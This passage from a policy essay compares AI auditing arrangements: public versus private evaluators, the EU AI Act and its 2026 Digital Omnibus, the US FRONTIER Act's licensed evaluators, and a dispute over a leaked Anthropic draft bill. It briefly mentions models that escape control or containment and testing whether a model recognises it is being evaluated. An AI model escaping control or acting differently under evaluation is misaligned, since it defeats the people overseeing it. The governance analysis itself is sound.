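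By this logic, a public body would test whether the shared model could attack a hospital network, because the testing method is sensitive, the danger is uncertain, and the potential victims never agreed to take the risk. A private evaluator could measure how often the model misreads tables, because the test is simple and its results wouldn't help a criminal.

This reasoning is less conclusive for missed heart attacks. The harm is severe, but regulators have long compared devices' output with patients' outcomes, and hundreds of firms may make such products. These factors would probably favor testing by the maker or a notified body, with a regulator judging the results. This goes beyond the researchers' claims, since their study excluded product audits.

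#### How well the comparison holds

The nine regimes mostly concern things with a known purpose. Engineers can rate a failure of an aircraft's flaps as catastrophic because they know what flaps do. A general model has no single rating because the same model could be critical to a bank's security, moderately important to its loan summaries and harmless in its marketing department. The three steps therefore work better for a particular test than for a model as a whole.

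The researchers' scores show how uncertain the comparison is. They rated each industry low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven factors, including the four that make an audit critical, and averaged the ratings. Company accounts scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, a range that includes the scores of six of the nine regimes. People who think the risks are modest and people who fear a catastrophe could therefore both use the method to support the arrangement they already preferred.

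Some of the measurements are also crude. The researchers used the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cares about an industry's risks, and they based their estimate of how uncertain those risks are partly on the number and length of technical standards.

A more basic problem is that the study describes who does the auditing now but doesn't measure whether the audits work. The researchers assume that a regime will be effective if its auditors suit the conditions in the industry. The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX give reason to doubt this, because they found serious failures of oversight in aviation, one of the industries where public bodies are most involved.

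Language model tests are also hard to divide by whether they need inside access. Checking whether a model recognized a black-box test can require examining its internal activity, so even a test that seems suitable for a private evaluator may need sensitive access.

The study's staffing estimates have similar limits. The study took the number of audit staff at US public bodies and scaled it to an American AI industry with $25 billion in yearly revenue. This turned the 1,200 staff in medical devices into 100 to 200, the 1,800 in aviation into 600 to 900, and the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity into 1,250 to 2,000. All the scaled figures exceed or roughly match the present size of AISI, but the method assumes that audits grow in proportion to revenue. If the same few developers sold ten times as much, the estimate would be ten times as many auditors, even if the number of models stayed the same.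 The study describes its figures as rough first estimates.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act combines parts of several arrangements. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while sector bodies oversee many of the products that companies build on them. The three invented products would each follow a different route.

The triage tool would be a high-risk AI system because EU device law already requires a notified body to assess it. As part of the same assessment, the notified body would check that the tool meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The developer and the AI Office are responsible for evaluating the underlying model for hacking ability, so the notified body wouldn't have to.

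The lending assistant would also be high-risk if it helped assess whether individuals can repay a loan. The provider checks its own compliance without a notified body, and the national authority that supervises the bank normally enforces the Act. An assistant that handled only loans to companies would fall outside this category.

The Act applies less directly to aviation. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy of the original proposal to amend the Act, only about a dozen articles apply to products under aviation law and similar legislation. The EU instead puts AI requirements into the aviation rules, which EASA drafts. The maintenance assistant may not be high-risk under the Act, because it is a workshop tool and not part of an aircraft. The repair shop would still have to follow EU maintenance rules.

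#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 8, 2026, amended this system before most of it had taken effect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, a notified body can certify the triage tool under device law alone.

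The Omnibus also aims to reduce repeated work. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, authorities should make sure that sector laws "do not create overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The text also states that a sector's own law may protect people as well as the AI Act does, or better. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert on the final text, describes a unified route for designating notified bodies, where the sector's law allows one, and a list of codes defining what each body may assess. The codes could help a medical software firm avoid an assessor whose expertise is limited to scanners and pacemakers, provided authorities check that each body has the expertise it lists.

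The regulation also amended the EU's machinery regulation and its main civil aviation regulation, according to its title as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

#### When one company makes both model and product

A developer could build the triage tool itself instead of selling its model to a medical software firm. The AI Office alone generally enforces the Act for a system if the same company made both the system and its general-purpose model. According to the European Parliament, the Omnibus extended this rule to companies in the same undertaking, so a developer can't change its supervisor by moving the product into a subsidiary. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the rule and the office's new enforcement powers began to apply. Those powers include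 inspections and fines.

Regulated products are largely an exception to supervision by the AI Office. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two groups that national authorities supervise instead, even if the model's developer also made the system. The first is products under the sector laws in the Act's first annex, which include medical devices and aircraft. The second is systems used by financial institutions that the Act leaves to financial supervisors.

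A national authority would therefore supervise a developer's own triage tool, and the AI Office would supervise the model behind it. The same split would apply to a lending assistant that a developer sold to a bank. If a fault in the model made both products fail, the AI Office could act against the developer while the national authorities dealt with the products.

A consumer chatbot that answers questions about chest pain is harder to assign to a supervisor. If it counts as a medical device, a national authority supervises it. If its developer can convincingly say that it isn't meant for medical use, the AI Office supervises it and would need clinicians to judge its answers. The developer's description of the product would therefore help determine who supervises it.

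### Outside evaluators in the bills before Congress

Congress has been considering several bills on frontier models. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day.

The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

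The evaluator would continually assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed it. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could challenge either.

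A bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have a new Commerce official license the evaluators. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan. The official would have to revoke the licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

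This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but disasters alone would be a poor way to identify lax ones. If an evaluator approves a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and the evaluator could keep its licence throughout. The official would have to repeat some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The bill also has each developer hire its own evaluator, whereas the auditors in the experiment did not choose their factories.

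*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. It also points out that the office could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover some of those models.

Obernolte's earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have established CAISI in law. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could therefore create one office that tests models and another that licenses private firms to test them.

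Neither office would necessarily examine the errors a model makes in use. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon or cyberattack, escaped control, or done something without human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A triage tool that missed 60 heart attacks in 60 hospitals would meet none of these conditions. The bill would override new state rules on frontier risks but leave states free to regulate how companies use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

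#### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its definitions of catastrophic harm were similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, and it also required outside evaluators, but it treated those evaluators very differently.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organizations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organizations that register with the department and certify themselves |
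| Standards for evaluators | The department sets minimum requirements | None, and the department can't add them later |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce secretary issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The department has to persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Overrides new state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier risks | Overrides similar rules, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

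Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the same comparison with the FRONTIER Act and adds that the draft would prevent the government from tightening its rules as AI advances. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft let developers pay evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the result. However, a developer could still choose a different evaluator for the next contract after receiving a harsh report.

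The critics were also concerned about the court's role. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a court could stop an official from blocking a model for political reasons. In June the administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about government action against itself than about the government's ability to control every developer. The FRONTIER Act also provides for court review, but it lets the secretary act first, which is safer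 if a model could do serious damage within days.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published ideas that didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Those ideas, set out in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, include at least one "qualified" independent evaluator for each frontier developer. The dispute is largely about who decides whether an evaluator is qualified.

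Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment. Either federal text would override SB 315, an Illinois measure that requires outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

### The four arrangements applied to three products

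The table shows a simple form of each arrangement. "Answers for a failure" means who would have to explain an error in use and could face penalties or claims for it.

| Arrangement | Product | Who tests the model | Who tests the product | Who can stop its use | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain regulators lead | Triage tool | The maker, as far as the developer allows | The maker; the device regulator reviews the results | Device regulator | The maker, and the hospital for how staff use it |
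| Domain regulators lead | Lending assistant | The bank, as far as the developer allows | The bank; examiners review the results | Bank supervisor | The bank |
| Domain regulators lead | Maintenance assistant | Probably no one in the sector | The supplier and the repair shop | Aviation authority | The shop and the mechanic |
| One AI regulator leads | Triage tool | AI regulator | The maker; the AI regulator reviews the results | AI regulator | The maker and hospital, and the developer if it broke the regulator's conditions |
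| One AI regulator leads | Lending assistant | AI regulator | The bank; the AI regulator reviews the results | AI regulator | The bank, and the developer if it broke the conditions |
| One AI regulator leads | Maintenance assistant | AI regulator | The supplier; the AI regulator reviews the results | AI regulator, or the aviation authority through its power over the shop | The shop and mechanic, and the developer if it broke the conditions |
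| Central evaluator supports | Triage tool | Central evaluator | The maker, with the evaluator's methods; the device regulator reviews the results | Device regulator | The maker and hospital |
| Central evaluator supports | Lending assistant | Central evaluator | The bank, with the evaluator's methods; examiners review the results | Bank supervisor | The bank |
| Central evaluator supports | Maintenance assistant | Central evaluator | The supplier and shop, with the evaluator's methods | Aviation authority | The shop and the mechanic |
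| Licensed private evaluators | Triage tool | Evaluator that the developer hires | Evaluator that the maker hires | Device regulator | The maker and hospital; the evaluator could lose its licence |
| Licensed private evaluators | Lending assistant | Evaluator that the developer hires | Evaluator that the bank hires | Bank supervisor | The bank; the evaluator could lose its licence |
| Licensed private evaluators | Maintenance assistant | Evaluator that the developer hires | Evaluator that the supplier hires | Aviation authority | The shop and mechanic; the evaluator could lose its licence |

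The choice of arrangement changes model testing far more than product testing. The maker or deployer has to pay for product tests in nearly every row, because it has the records and knows how people use the tool. The repair shop would gain the most from a central evaluator or an AI regulator, since it is the least able to test a model itself.

A device regulator can withdraw the triage tool in all but one of the arrangements. Stopping the model itself requires power over the developer, which an AI regulator would have by design. The other three arrangements would need an additional power, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

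Dividing the work can also make it harder to establish who was at fault. Suppose a central evaluator reports that a model reads stroke symptoms reliably, the device regulator clears a triage tool built on the model partly for that reason, and patients then die because the tool misses strokes in handwritten notes. The evaluator can say it tested only typed notes, and the regulator can say it relied on the evaluator. A written agreement could make the evaluator responsible for the accuracy of its measurements and the regulator responsible for deciding whether they apply to the product. The regulator would then have had to check whether the tests covered handwritten notes before it cleared the tool.
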